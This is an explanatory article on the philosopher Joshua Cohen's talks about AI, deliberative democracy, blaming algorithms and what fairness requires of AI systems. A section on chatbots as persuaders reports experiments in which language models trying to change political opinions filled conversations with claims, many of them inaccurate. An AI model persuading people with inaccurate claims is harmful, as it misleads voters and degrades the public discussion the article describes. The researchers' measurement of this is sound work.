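# Joshua Cohen's talks on AI and democratic deliberation

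## Who is Joshua Cohen, and what does he think democracy requires?

Joshua Cohen is a political philosopher best known for his work on deliberative democracy, the view that democracy requires public reasoning among free and equal citizens as well as voting. Since 2021 he has spoken about artificial intelligence at academic events, most of them at the University of Oxford. He judges AI by ideas about public discussion and fair cooperation that he has worked on for much of his career.

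### Career and posts

Cohen received his doctorate in philosophy from Harvard in 1979. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1977 to 2005 and at Stanford from 2005 to 2014. His books include *On Democracy*, written with Joel Rogers, and *Philosophy, Politics, Democracy*. Cohen studied under John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice*, and took much of his vocabulary from him, including the description of citizens as "free and equal".

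In 2014 Cohen left Stanford for a full-time post at Apple University, where he had already been spending part of his time, according to Leiter Reports' *Cohen from Stanford to Apple University* (2014). Steve Jobs had set up Apple University in 2008 to teach Apple's own employees. Cohen therefore works in the industry whose effect on public life he assesses. He was Acting Dean there in 2024, and his most recent Oxford biography gives his title as Senior Faculty Director. Stanford Law School's profile page, *Joshua Cohen*, carries a story from the news site Quartz reporting that Apple would not let him talk to the press. If that restriction held, it would help explain why his views on AI have to be gathered from university events.

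Cohen has also been a Distinguished Senior Fellow in law, philosophy and political science at the University of California, Berkeley, since July 2015. The post began at one day a week and centred on a workshop where visiting speakers presented unfinished papers. He also edits *Boston Review*, a magazine of politics and ideas. According to the magazine's history, he joined its editorial board in 1991 and became editor-in-chief in 1993. He now shares that position with Deborah Chasman, and both signed the magazine's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

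### The talks on AI, and what survives of them

Cohen has appeared, or is due to appear, at five events on AI. The record of them is uneven.

- On 16 February 2021 he spoke at the launch of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, on a panel about AI and democracy. The other panellists were Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist. The Institute's director, the philosopher John Tasioulas, took the chair. The event page from the Institute for Ethics in AI (2021) includes a video, and the University of Oxford hosts captions of the whole discussion.
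- On 26 January 2023 he was a discussant at a Stanford seminar on the Tanner Lectures of Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Tanner Lecture* (2023) lists him alongside the philosopher Renée Jorgensen. The summary on Lazar's research group's website, MINT Lab's *Tanner Lectures*, covers the comments on the two lectures but not the seminar. Cohen's contribution may still appear in print: Lazar, in *The Algorithmic City*, announces an Oxford University Press book of the lectures with a commentary by Cohen.
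- On 6 June 2024 he gave the Institute's Annual Lecture, "The Reach of Fairness", about what fairness demands of machine learning. A video exists, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *'The Reach of Fairness'* (2024) includes Cohen's abstract. The main written account is by two doctoral students, Ward and Rivers, in *Write Up*.
- On 7 June 2024 an Institute workshop opened with a panel on the previous day's lecture. Rivers, in a second *Write Up*, praises Cohen's answers in the question session as nuanced and insightful but quotes only one sentence of them.
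- For the academic year 2026–27, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* lists Cohen as a speaker in a series on AI research. The listing gives no date or title for his session.

The 2021 captions contain Cohen's fullest spoken statement on democracy, but they were generated by software, have errors, and don't name the speakers. They turn the political scientist Adam Przeworski into "Adam Sawhorse Gear" and the adjective "Habermasian" into "Hober Mocean". Cohen's long opening statement is still easy to identify, because Tasioulas calls on him by name just before it and turns to Landemore just after. Some of the short interjections later in the evening are harder to attribute. The video is a more reliable source for Cohen's exact words.

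### Why elections are not enough

Tasioulas opened the 2021 discussion by asking Cohen why democracy has to be more than a set of formal institutions. Cohen started with the minimalist theory, as he would in a university course. On this view, democracy is a competition for power, settled by elections and followed by a peaceful transfer. Cohen named Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* as the classic statement, and Norberto Bobbio and Przeworski as later proponents.

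Teachers of the subject usually add that minimalism sets a rather low bar. Cohen admitted that this had become harder to say. Six weeks earlier, on 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump had stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat, and a peaceful transfer of power now looked like a considerable achievement. Cohen still declined to lower the standard. He said the attack showed how much the minimum is worth, but it gave no reason to think that the minimum is all people should want from democracy.

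In his account, they should want self-government, in which people who regard one another as free and equal form opinions together, turn those opinions into political programmes, and try to make the programmes law. Cohen thinks a country where most citizens had no real part in this process would lack most of what makes democracy attractive, even if it held honest elections and handed over power on time. A minimalist would still call that country a democracy.

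Later in the panel, Tasioulas asked whether democracy is valuable in itself or only as a way of reaching good decisions. Cohen said both, but gave them different weights. He said democracy has value in itself because it is a way for equals, each capable of moral judgement, to make decisions. He recalled Martin Luther King's last speech, in Memphis, which praised "the right to protest for right". Democracy also has to solve problems, but Cohen did not think it needed to decide consistently better than the alternatives, and he knew of little conclusive evidence that it does. He thought it has to be "pretty good", since people will tolerate only so much bad performance from a system that is admirable in principle.

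Minimalists have one advantage, which Cohen did not discuss. Their test is easy to apply because anyone can see whether the loser of an election leaves office. Self-government through discussion comes in degrees, and two observers can disagree about how much of it a country has. The two theories also differ on what counts as damage to democracy. For a minimalist, a new technology threatens democracy if it corrupts elections or helps a loser cling to power. On Cohen's view, it can do harm long before that, by making it harder for citizens to learn about a problem or talk it over.

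### The informal public sphere

The discussion Cohen has in mind happens mostly outside legislatures, courts and agencies, in what he calls the informal public sphere, a term from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In an earlier piece for Boston Review, he wrote that it takes place at work, in churches and parks, in families and at school. He added that elections focus this conversation, but that it continues between them.

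Citizens notice problems that officials have missed, bring them to public attention, suggest remedies, and argue about whether the problems deserve action. Public opinion and civic activism form through this process. Activism also feeds back into the discussion, and the effects eventually reach the people who hold formal power. In Cohen's account, democracy therefore has two tracks, one in which citizens discuss and press their concerns and another in which officials make binding decisions.

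Landemore objected to this division on the panel. She shares the ideal of laws that emerge from reasoned exchange among equals, but she doubts that free-flowing talk will yield a sensible agenda for politicians, and she compared the idea to faith in an invisible hand. She would rather have ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, take turns legislating. Cohen did not reply at that point because Tasioulas moved on to Shadbolt. Cohen does not quite expect the informal sphere to run itself, and her objection is a serious one for anyone who does. He attaches demanding conditions to it, and by his own account a public sphere that fails them will set a poor agenda. He and Landemore still disagree about whether citizens should also hold the power to decide, and many of the same conditions would matter inside an assembly chosen by lot.

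### Equal freedom to communicate

Cohen calls the standard substantively equal communicative freedom. He developed it with Archon Fung, a professor of citizenship and self-government at Harvard. In *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* (2021), they set two kinds of requirement for a healthy public sphere: each person should have certain rights and opportunities, and certain norms and dispositions must be widespread among participants. They then use these requirements to compare twentieth-century mass media with social media.

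The word "substantively" distinguishes a real chance from a merely legal one. The law may allow everyone to address the town council, but a night-shift worker gains little from that if the council meets only in the evening. Cohen also asks for chances that are both "good and equal", and chances can be one without the other. If nobody can find out what the council is planning, everyone's chances are equally bad. Some people have good chances when their neighbourhood can afford a planning lawyer, but those chances are unequal if the next neighbourhood can't afford one.

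In the panel, Cohen listed four opportunities, which the following example illustrates. The example is not Cohen's own, as he set out these standards before ChatGPT existed. Suppose a town council proposes to allow four-storey blocks of flats on streets of single houses. A tenant on one of those streets, who has never read a planning document, asks a chatbot what the proposal would mean.

The first opportunity is to express one's views. A chatbot may help by turning rough notes into a clear comment for the council, especially for someone who finds formal writing hard or is working in a second language. Whether the tenant has an equal chance depends on how other people use the same tool. If a developer uses it to file five hundred comments under invented names, the tenant's single letter will be hard to find among them.

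Cohen's next requirement is access to information that is "instructive" and comes from reliable sources. A chatbot that recites the planning code is accurate but teaches the tenant nothing. One that explains in plain language that a fifth of the new flats will have below-market rents is instructive, but its answer is wrong if the council dropped that clause in a later draft. The second failure is harder to notice, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. A link to the current draft would at least let the tenant check.

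People also need good and equal chances to hear a wide range of views, and accuracy does not guarantee this. The chatbot might report every fact correctly, give the case for more housing and the worry about parking, and still leave out tenants' fear that landlords will sell up and evict them. A neighbour could leave out the same thing, but hundreds of neighbours would leave out different things. If half the town consults the same chatbot, the same gap may recur in hundreds of conversations.

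The fourth opportunity is to explore interests and ideas with other people, to reach common understandings and advance common concerns. No chatbot can provide this alone. A tenant who is well informed, with a good letter and a fair grasp of the arguments, may still not have spoken to anyone else. The chatbot could help by mentioning that the tenants' association meets on Thursday. At that meeting, the tenant might find that some neighbours fear higher rents and others fear demolition, and that both groups could support a guaranteed right to return to the new building.

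Privacy came up later in the panel as another support for democratic participation. One speaker, probably Cohen though the captions do not settle it, doubted that people under constant threat of exposure would feel empowered as vigilant citizens. The tenant, for example, may never ask the chatbot about eviction if they suspect that the landlord could see the questions.

### Norms that sustain the discussion

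People can have rights and opportunities, both on paper and in practice, and still use them to lie or bully. Cohen therefore said that the whole system depends on how participants are disposed to behave, and he named concern for truth, the common good and civility.

Caring about truth means trying to get things right. Cohen contrasted this with the view of Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who holds that justice is whatever benefits the stronger party. He asked whether the point goes without saying, and answered, "apparently not". In the housing case, a tenant who cares about truth stops using the one-fifth figure after learning that it is out of date, even though it makes a good argument.

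The norm of concern for the common good still allows plenty of conflict. Cohen described politics as a contest between views about how to deal with shared concerns, so he expects people to disagree about what the common good requires. A tenant can argue forcefully about rent, but under this norm the complaint should be part of a case that homeowners could also consider, about how the town should house its people.

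Cohen used "civility" to mean what Rawls called the duty of civility, which is the duty to justify political positions to others in ways that respect their equal standing, rather than etiquette. A letter that a chatbot has made courteous still breaches this duty if its argument rests on the claim that homeowners' interests do not count. An angry letter meets the duty if it gives the homeowners reasons they could weigh as equals. Tasioulas added that the duty applies especially to officials, who owe citizens suitable reasons for the decisions that affect them, so a council that politely rejected the proposal without explanation would still fail in its duty.

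All of these demands fall on people. Two years later, Cohen and Fung (2023) put the point more strongly in *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere*, arguing that digital technology will deliver its democratic potential only if participants deepen their sense of responsibility for how communication proceeds. In the housing dispute, the tenant is still responsible for deciding whether to check the chatbot's figure before repeating it at Thursday's meeting.

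## Does Cohen blame technology for the state of public debate?

Cohen mostly does not blame technology. He thinks politics and economics explain more of what is wrong with public debate than digital tools do, and that people who blame the tools often overlook whoever chose them. He does, however, blame the internet for serious damage to journalism, and has done so since at least 2009.

### His early view of the internet

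On 28 February 2009, Cohen spoke about information technology and democracy at an American Academy of Arts and Sciences symposium whose sponsors included Microsoft and Google. He insisted that the internet had not put a Democrat in the White House, according to *Democracy 2.0*, a notice from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). Barack Obama had become president five weeks earlier, and many people gave the internet some of the credit.

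In the talk, which Boston Review published, Cohen warned that almost nothing could yet be said with confidence because Facebook and Twitter were too new for anyone to have measured their effects. He still judged the internet against an ideal public discussion, which would be reasoned, draw on high-quality information, and give everyone cheap access to information and an equal chance of influence.

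Cohen was undecided about whether the internet made discussion more reasoned. Critics feared that people would talk only to those who agreed with them, and only 10–15 percent of the links on conservative or liberal blogs led to blogs on the other side. But people mostly talk to the like-minded offline too, except at work. Bloggers were also strong partisans to begin with, and he saw no evidence yet that the two camps were drifting further apart.

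Cohen was more optimistic about access to information, which had become easier for everyone to find, though he said there was no evidence that citizens knew more as a result. Opportunities for influence had also improved, but less evenly. Boston Review printed 10,000 copies every two months and had more than 200,000 online visitors in the same period. Most online writers had no such audience, because a few sites drew the bulk of the traffic and the rest risked going unnoticed.

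Cohen worried most about the quality of information, and on this point he called enthusiasm for a decentralised electronic public sphere "not only misplaced but dangerous". Newspapers had relied on income from classified advertisements, which free listings on sites such as Craigslist were destroying. Fifteen thousand journalists had lost their jobs in the previous year. Cohen argued that bloggers could not replace them, because bloggers lacked the money, access, training and legal protection that investigative reporting needs, and depended on newspapers for much of their material.

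Cohen could trace each step of this causal claim about technology, from lost advertising to fewer reporters to a public that learns less about what powerful people are doing. He had no comparable chain of evidence that the internet was polarising the country, so he withheld judgement on that.

### Mass media and digital media compared

Twelve years later, Cohen and Fung compared social media with the American mass media of the decades after the Second World War. They found that neither system was better in every respect. Fung summarised their findings at an online book launch in early 2021, which the research institute Data & Society reproduces in full in *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*.

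Digital media did better than older media at letting people speak. Fung recalled writing angry opinion pieces as a graduate student and having every one rejected, while newspaper columnists could reach the public each week. With digital media, people without money or connections had a better chance of reaching an audience and finding others who shared their concerns. Digital media also offered a wider range of views than professional journalists, who had often attended the same schools and absorbed the same norms, and who relied heavily on government sources.

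The older media had the advantage in truth-seeking and civility. Journalists made many mistakes, but their training and professional standards pushed them to expose falsehoods. In Fung's view, many social media users care more about posting things they agree with. The verdict on access to information was mixed because more reliable material is available than before, but there is also far more noise.

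Some of these gains and losses come from the same change. Editors who rejected Fung's articles also rejected a lot of nonsense, and without those editors, both reach the public. Fung's examples of today's diversity of opinion include disputes over whether the climate is changing and whether people should wear masks. A wider range of views helps citizens only if they have some way to tell which claims are true.

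Fung attributed much of the early optimism about the internet to his and others' failure to see "how awful we, as human beings, are" when interacting on a platform. At the Oxford panel that February, Cohen also recalled the hope that digital technology would revive the public sphere, and said it had soon faded. By 2023, Cohen and Fung were saying that the democratic use of technology depends on ethical conviction, political engagement, regulation and good design. On that view, a platform's effects depend partly on what its owners, users and regulators do with it.

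### The charge of an "epistemic coup"

The most direct test of Cohen's position came when Tasioulas read the panel a passage from a recent New York Times essay by Shoshana Zuboff. Zuboff is a Harvard scholar known for her work on "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting personal data to predict and influence behaviour.

Zuboff argued that three questions define an information society: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who gets to decide. A social network company, for instance, knows what millions of people read, decides whether researchers may see that information, and bases its authority to refuse them on its claim to own the data. Zuboff objected that technology firms are now the answer to all three questions, although nobody elected them to govern. They claim to own personal information, then defend their position by controlling critical information systems.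 She called this an "epistemic coup", meaning a seizure of power over knowledge.

Cohen praised Zuboff's work but called the passage "incredibly exaggerated". According to the University of Oxford's captions, he objected to the larger claim about control but not to the worry about dominance over communication infrastructure. The passage reminded him of people close to technology companies who boast about how wonderful their industry is, then announce a few years later that it is the most horrible thing in the world.

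He then turned to American politics, where Trump had won 74 million votes in 2020 but Joe Biden had won more than any candidate in history. Biden's victory depended on states such as Georgia and Wisconsin, where Stacey Abrams, Ben Wikler and others had spent years organising. The Democratic Party had also broken with the "market fundamentalism" that, in Cohen's account, had dominated it since the 1970s, well before Bill Clinton. It was now willing to spend heavily on economic recovery and climate, and to confront racial injustice. Cohen admitted that American politics was in a dangerous state. Still, people had changed a party's programme and won an election through ordinary political work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few companies control what the public knows.

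These facts answer only part of Zuboff's charge. A firm can have unaccountable power over information without being able to choose the president or write a party's platform. Election results are also an unreliable measure of the public sphere's health because they can reverse quickly, as they did when Trump won Georgia and Wisconsin in 2024. Cohen's examples show that organising still mattered in 2020, but they leave open who should decide what platforms may collect, conceal or promote.

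Tasioulas suggested that attacks on big technology firms might distract from deeper problems with capitalism, and pointed out that the mainstream media had largely supported the Iraq war before social media had much influence. Cohen agreed that the problems were older. He said that politics and media were also fragmented in Germany in 1928, and that digital technology obviously had nothing to do with it.

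Cohen made a similar point about inequality, which he thought had shaped modern politics. The success of technology firms may have contributed to inequality, but he did not think anyone regarded them as the main cause. He added that failures of trade policy had done political damage independently of digital technology.

Cohen did accept that the dominance of some firms is a serious antitrust problem. For decades, American competition policy had followed the Chicago school, which judged harm to consumers mainly by prices. That test is of little use when a service is free to users. Cohen cited the legal scholar Dina Srinivasan's argument that Facebook first competed with MySpace by promising better privacy. Once its rivals had faded, Facebook could offer less privacy and keep its users, so its dominance harmed them by lowering the quality of the product.

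Landemore also thought Zuboff blamed the wrong culprit, but she was harsher about the politicians. She recalled Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress and called the senators' ignorance a disgrace. If legislators don't understand an industry and don't regulate it, she said, nobody should be surprised when companies "take over and do what they want". She attributed this to the rich being overrepresented, both in Congress and in its decisions.

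Landemore conceded more to Zuboff than Cohen did. She accepted that people had ended up in filter bubbles and that companies had taken power, and disputed only where the failure began. Fung was also uneasy about that power. His concern was close to Zuboff's question about who decides, though he didn't use the language of a coup. Data & Society recorded him saying at the book launch that the removal of Trump from major platforms, and of the social network Parler from app stores and Amazon's servers, had made public control over such decisions more urgent. He said the companies were now making "big, big consequential decisions all on their own".

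### Why he calls blaming the algorithm fetishism

Cohen's other objection concerns responsibility. Earlier in the panel, Tasioulas asked about algorithms that discriminate, and Cohen answered with some history. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could determine if any given statement in formal logic was provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that none could. To prove this, they first had to define "mechanical procedure" precisely, and Turing's definition became a foundation of computer science.

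Cohen called it "literally nonsense" to say that the algorithm did it when an organisation uses one to allocate loans or hospital beds. An algorithm, in the sense he meant, is a definite procedure, and there are infinitely many of them, so somebody has picked this one over the alternatives. He described blaming the algorithm as fetishism, because it credits a procedure with a magical power of its own. He told those responsible to "look in the mirror", since they choose the purpose, the data and the model, and blaming the algorithm excuses them.

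The same reasoning applies to a social media feed. Suppose a company ranks posts by how long they hold people's attention, and furious posts hold it longest. The ranking procedure promotes those posts because managers chose attention as the target and engineers built a model to predict it. The company can change either the target or the model. Users who share the posts have some responsibility too, but they did not set the target and may not know what it is.

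Cohen's argument is therefore a reason to stop blaming "technology" in the abstract, but it doesn't excuse technology companies. If feeds make public debate worse, his argument implies that the people who design and own them are responsible. In that respect it fits fairly well with Zuboff's demand that somebody answer for how these systems work, even though Cohen used his other evidence to resist her conclusion.

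The argument has to be applied carefully to systems that learn from data, because their designers can make every design decision and still not foresee the result. Dozens of people may have made small decisions, none of which looked harmful. It is still reasonable to hold a company responsible for testing a system and for leaving it running after harm appears. But it may be complicated to work out who chose the result, and sometimes it is more useful to ask who could have stopped it.

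### The contact-tracing apps

Cohen's example of a public debate that went wrong came from the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments and companies developed phone apps to warn people who had been near someone infected, and a large argument followed over whether the apps threatened privacy. Cohen thought most participants misunderstood what contact tracing is.

The apps provided only what he called exposure notification, telling people that they had been close to an infected person for long enough to matter. A human contact tracer also explains how to get a test and what to tell an employer, and helps the person find support while isolating. Cohen had learned this in training courses, and had certificates from Johns Hopkins University and, it appears from the captions, the World Health Organization. He had volunteered as a tracer, but the programmes never used him.

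He had also worked on one of the privacy-protecting apps and had shared the enthusiasm he was criticising. In his view, public discussion had put too much emphasis on information and too little on the large workforce needed to act on it. Infections in the United States were falling by February 2021, but he had read nobody who credited the apps. India's Aarogya Setu had millions of users, but he doubted it had done much good either.

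Landemore replied that researchers at Oxford had recently found a benefit. Her description is garbled in the captions, but they include a figure of 2.3 percent, which matches a study of the app used in England and Wales. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated that each additional percentage point of the population using the app reduced cases by 0.8 percent by one method and 2.3 percent by another. About 28 percent of the population used it regularly, and they estimated that it had prevented hundreds of thousands of infections by the end of 2020.

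Cohen was talking mainly about the United States, but this is strong evidence against his wider suggestion that the apps achieved little. His complaint about the debate still holds, because a warning prevents infections only if the person who receives it stays at home. Someone who would lose a week's wages may not, and arguments about encryption did nothing to help them.

The example also shows what Cohen means by causes outside technology. Journalists, academics and engineers shaped the agenda by focusing on the apps, which they found more interesting than sick pay or the recruitment of tracers. No platform had to suppress discussion of those subjects. This is awkward for Cohen's hopes, because he relies on citizens, in open discussion, to notice what officials have missed.

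### How far the historical argument goes

Weimar Germany shows that a public can fragment without digital technology, but not that digital technology adds nothing now. Similarly, people developed lung cancer before cigarettes became common, yet cigarettes cause most cases today. To measure how much a platform contributes, researchers have to compare people who use it, or a particular version of it, with similar people who do not.

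Much of the disagreement is about that contribution. Sander (2025), in *Social Media, Democracy, and the Popular Public Sphere*, quotes a 2022 speech in which Obama called social media "one of the biggest reasons for democracies weakening". Cohen's evidence on inequality and trade gives some reason to doubt that ranking. But it does not rule out that social media has a smaller effect or makes the older problems worse, for example by helping a politician turn anger about lost jobs into anger at immigrants.

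In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar conjectures that platform design is at least partly to blame for the faults of the digital public sphere. He adds that even if this is in doubt, changing the design is still an important way to repair them. Cohen could therefore be right about where the trouble started and still have good reason to want different platforms.

### Chatbots as persuaders

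When Cohen replied to Zuboff, the technology they were discussing mostly distributed what people had written. Chatbots now also write arguments, and researchers have begun to measure how persuasive they are.

The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had them discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. The conversations covered 707 issues across three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group.

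Under the settings the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, a conversation moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and changes to its instructions by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, or with statements that looked like them. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Under the most persuasive settings, roughly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

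In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI model changes support for candidates. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned about 2,300 people to talk to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

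These effects may be smaller in a real campaign, where nobody pays voters to talk with an AI that opposes their candidate. On the other hand, developers have since released much more capable models.

The results bear most directly on two of Cohen's conditions, access to reliable information and a concern for truth, though this is an interpretation and neither Cohen nor the researchers made the connection. A voter in such a conversation receives a lot of material that looks informative but has little chance to check it before forming an opinion. Equal chances of influence are also threatened if one campaign can afford millions of these conversations and a tenants' association cannot.

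The experiments also partly support Cohen's point about algorithms. The models' persuasive power depended heavily on training and instructions, which people choose. But when the researchers asked the models to persuade, the models also made inaccurate claims that the researchers had not asked for. A campaign that gave the same instruction would be responsible for the resulting falsehoods, even if nobody on its staff had wanted or written them.

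## What does fairness require of AI systems, in Cohen's view?

Cohen thinks fairness requires much more than algorithms that treat social groups alike. In "The Reach of Fairness", his 2024 Oxford lecture, he said the debate had been "painting on too small a canvas". He developed the argument with Lydia Liu, a computer scientist at Princeton. The syllabus for Liu's spring course, *Responsible AI in Societal Deployment* (Princeton University, 2024), assigns a "Cohen and Liu manuscript" for a late-April class. In November, Princeton University (2024) advertised a session in which Liu would present "The Reach of Fairness" as joint work.

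Much of the debate Cohen wants to widen is statistical. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 60 would do it well, and in group B only 30, perhaps because the groups had different schooling. In both groups, a screening algorithm passes 80 percent of the good applicants and 20 percent of the rest. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it passes 56 people from group A and 38 from group B. Of those it passes, 86 percent from group A would do the job well, compared with 63 percent from group B. When groups differ like this, an algorithm that makes mistakes can't equalise all of these figures at once. Researchers call this the impossibility of fairness, and they disagree about which figures matter most.

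Cohen starts instead from the idea of fair cooperation among free and equal persons, and asks what else it demands.

### Unfairness without a disadvantaged group

Cohen thinks the common explanation of why discrimination is wrong leaves out some serious wrongs. That explanation is group subordination, the systematic disadvantaging of a social group. His main example of what it leaves out is religious accommodation in American employment law, under which an employer may have to adjust a shift or a dress code to a worker's beliefs. Ward and Rivers quote him saying that people ask for accommodation "as bearers of a conviction", not as members of a disadvantaged group. Without accommodation, a worker may have to give up either the job or the belief, which Cohen calls a "cruel choice".

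In the best-known recent case, the clothing chain Abercrombie & Fitch turned down a Muslim woman for a job because of her headscarf. She won in the Supreme Court in 2015, and Olson recalls in *A Hijab and a Hunch* that the ruling united justices across the usual ideological lines. That case could still be about subordination, since American Muslims face prejudice as a group. A clearer example for Cohen's purpose is Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian postal worker who refused to work on Sundays. In his case, the Court unanimously made it harder in 2023 for employers to reject requests for religious accommodation. Evangelical Christians are numerous and politically powerful in the United States, so subordination does little to explain why Groff had a claim.

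Cohen also borrows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow requirement that people must meet to reach a wide range of opportunities. For example, if most employers check credit records, one period of debt can close off most jobs. Some American laws stop employers from asking on application forms about current employment, credit history or criminal convictions. These laws may help disadvantaged groups indirectly, but Cohen thinks their direct purpose is to remove a bottleneck. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) presents Fishkin's theory as a way out of "zero-sum struggles" over equal opportunity. If people can reach the same opportunities in other ways, they no longer have to fight over who meets one narrow requirement.

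For a hiring algorithm, this means passing the group tests is not enough. Cohen would see a reason to change an algorithm that rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than six months, even if it rejects men and women, and Black and white applicants, at the same rates. The reason is stronger if the vendor sells the same algorithm to hundreds of employers, because an applicant rejected by one firm will then face the same rule at the next. A tool that marks down applicants who can't work on Saturdays would impose a cruel choice on observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists, however it scored on race and sex.

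Every job requirement is a bottleneck that keeps somebody out, but few people want hospitals to ignore medical licences. Cohen therefore needs a way to separate justified requirements from unjustified ones, presumably by asking how much the requirement matters to the work and how many other routes remain open. Removing a bottleneck can also hurt a disadvantaged group. Employers who can't ask about convictions may use an applicant's race to guess whether they have one, and economists have reported this effect after some American states and cities took the question off application forms.

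Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, questioned how new Cohen's point was. According to Rivers, he asked at the workshop the day after the lecture how far discrimination law in the EU and the UK had already moved beyond group subordination, and whether its rules on direct and indirect discrimination would cover Cohen's cases. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as religion. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The Saturday rule could well count as indirect discrimination. The six-month rule is harder to challenge because unemployment is not a protected characteristic in British law, so a claimant would have to show that the rule particularly disadvantages a protected group, such as women or disabled people. Existing law therefore covers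 some of Cohen's concerns, but his argument about bottlenecks goes further.

Cohen adds to the older concern with fairness to groups, a problem that is still far from solved. Keswani and Celis warn in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* that classifiers that count as fair by technical measures can still leave marginalised groups worse off.

### The kidney waiting list

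Even an algorithm with no unfair barriers makes decisions only about the people who reach it. Cohen illustrated this with the allocation of kidneys for transplant. Each year there are more patients on the waiting list than kidneys, so somebody has to balance their claims. Designers of algorithms usually consider only whether the allocation is fair to the people on the list. One can also ask whether it is fair to everyone who needs a kidney, and whether people have fair access to healthcare, or to health itself.

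They miss unequal access to the waiting list. In a hypothetical case, 100 people in a rich district and 100 in a poor district need a kidney. In the rich district 80 get onto the list, but in the poor district only 40 do, because the others have no regular doctor, can't afford the tests or don't know that a transplant is possible. There are 30 kidneys, and the algorithm gives every patient on the list the same 25 percent chance, so the rich district receives 20 kidneys and the poor district 10. Nobody on the list has a complaint against the algorithm, yet a sick person in the poor district is half as likely to receive a kidney as one in the rich district.

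The hospital could correct this in the algorithm by sending 15 kidneys to each district. Patients on the list from the poor district would then have a 37.5 percent chance of getting one and those from the rich district about 19 percent, which is hard to justify to two equally ill people. It would be better to get the missing patients onto the list. Even then, people in the poor district might have more kidney disease because of worse food or untreated diabetes.

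Cohen concluded that fair organisational decisions do "too little, too late" for equality of opportunity, if the aim is a society where the circumstances of people's birth don't determine how their lives go. Computer scientists have reached similar views. In *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that only a small fraction of possible fairness interventions translate into technical fixes.

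At the workshop, the Oxford philosopher Linda Eggert took this further, calling algorithmic fairness "something of a holy grail" and worrying that it might be obsolete. She argued that unfair algorithms are not enough to make a society unjust, though an unjust society may be enough to produce them. She asked what the point of developing fair algorithms is if the goal is social justice. Narayanan (2025) is similarly doubtful in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, saying that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

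There are two reasons to resist Eggert's conclusion. First, algorithms can worsen existing injustice. If a hiring algorithm rejects an applicant for being unemployed, the applicant stays unemployed for longer and does worse at the next screening. Second, unfairness in how patients are ranked on a transplant waiting list can be fatal. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a system under which some younger patients seem unable to get a liver, no matter how ill they are. Fairer access to healthcare would not save a 30-year-old whom the formula ranks too low.

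A company could also misuse Cohen's argument by saying that the real injustice lies in schools or housing and leaving its algorithm alone. Cohen had ruled out that excuse in 2021, when he told people who blame algorithms to look in the mirror. Adams-Prassl raised a related worry that companies might use their corporate structure to disguise who is responsible. He suggested moving from discussions of keeping a human "in" or "on" the loop to keeping one "above" it. This presumably means that an identifiable person should be responsible for a system's purpose as well as its individual outputs.

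### The difference principle

Equality of opportunity, however well a society achieves it, leaves open how much the winners and losers of a fair competition should receive. Cohen therefore turned to Rawls's theory of justice, which has two principles:

- Each person has an equal claim to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, compatible with the same liberties for everyone else.
- Economic inequalities must be attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and must be of greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

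The requirement to benefit the least advantaged is called the difference principle. Suppose a country can choose between three economic policies. Everyone earns 20 under the first. The poorest earn 30 and the richest 100 under the second, and the poorest earn 25 and the richest 200 under the third. The difference principle favours the second policy. It allows inequality that raises the incomes of the poorest, but it rules out the extra wealth of the third policy because the poorest would earn less than under the second. Rawls gave the basic liberties priority, so a government could not restrict speech to raise the minimum income.

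Cohen proposed using this principle to guide the development of AI. In particular, he considered how developers might build large language models to benefit lower-skilled workers. People would then have to assess both whether a model treats its users alike and whether companies should have built a different kind of model.

Ward and Rivers say he drew on "cutting-edge empirical research" but do not name it. The best-known study that fits the description is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. In the version published in 2025, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average with the assistant. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

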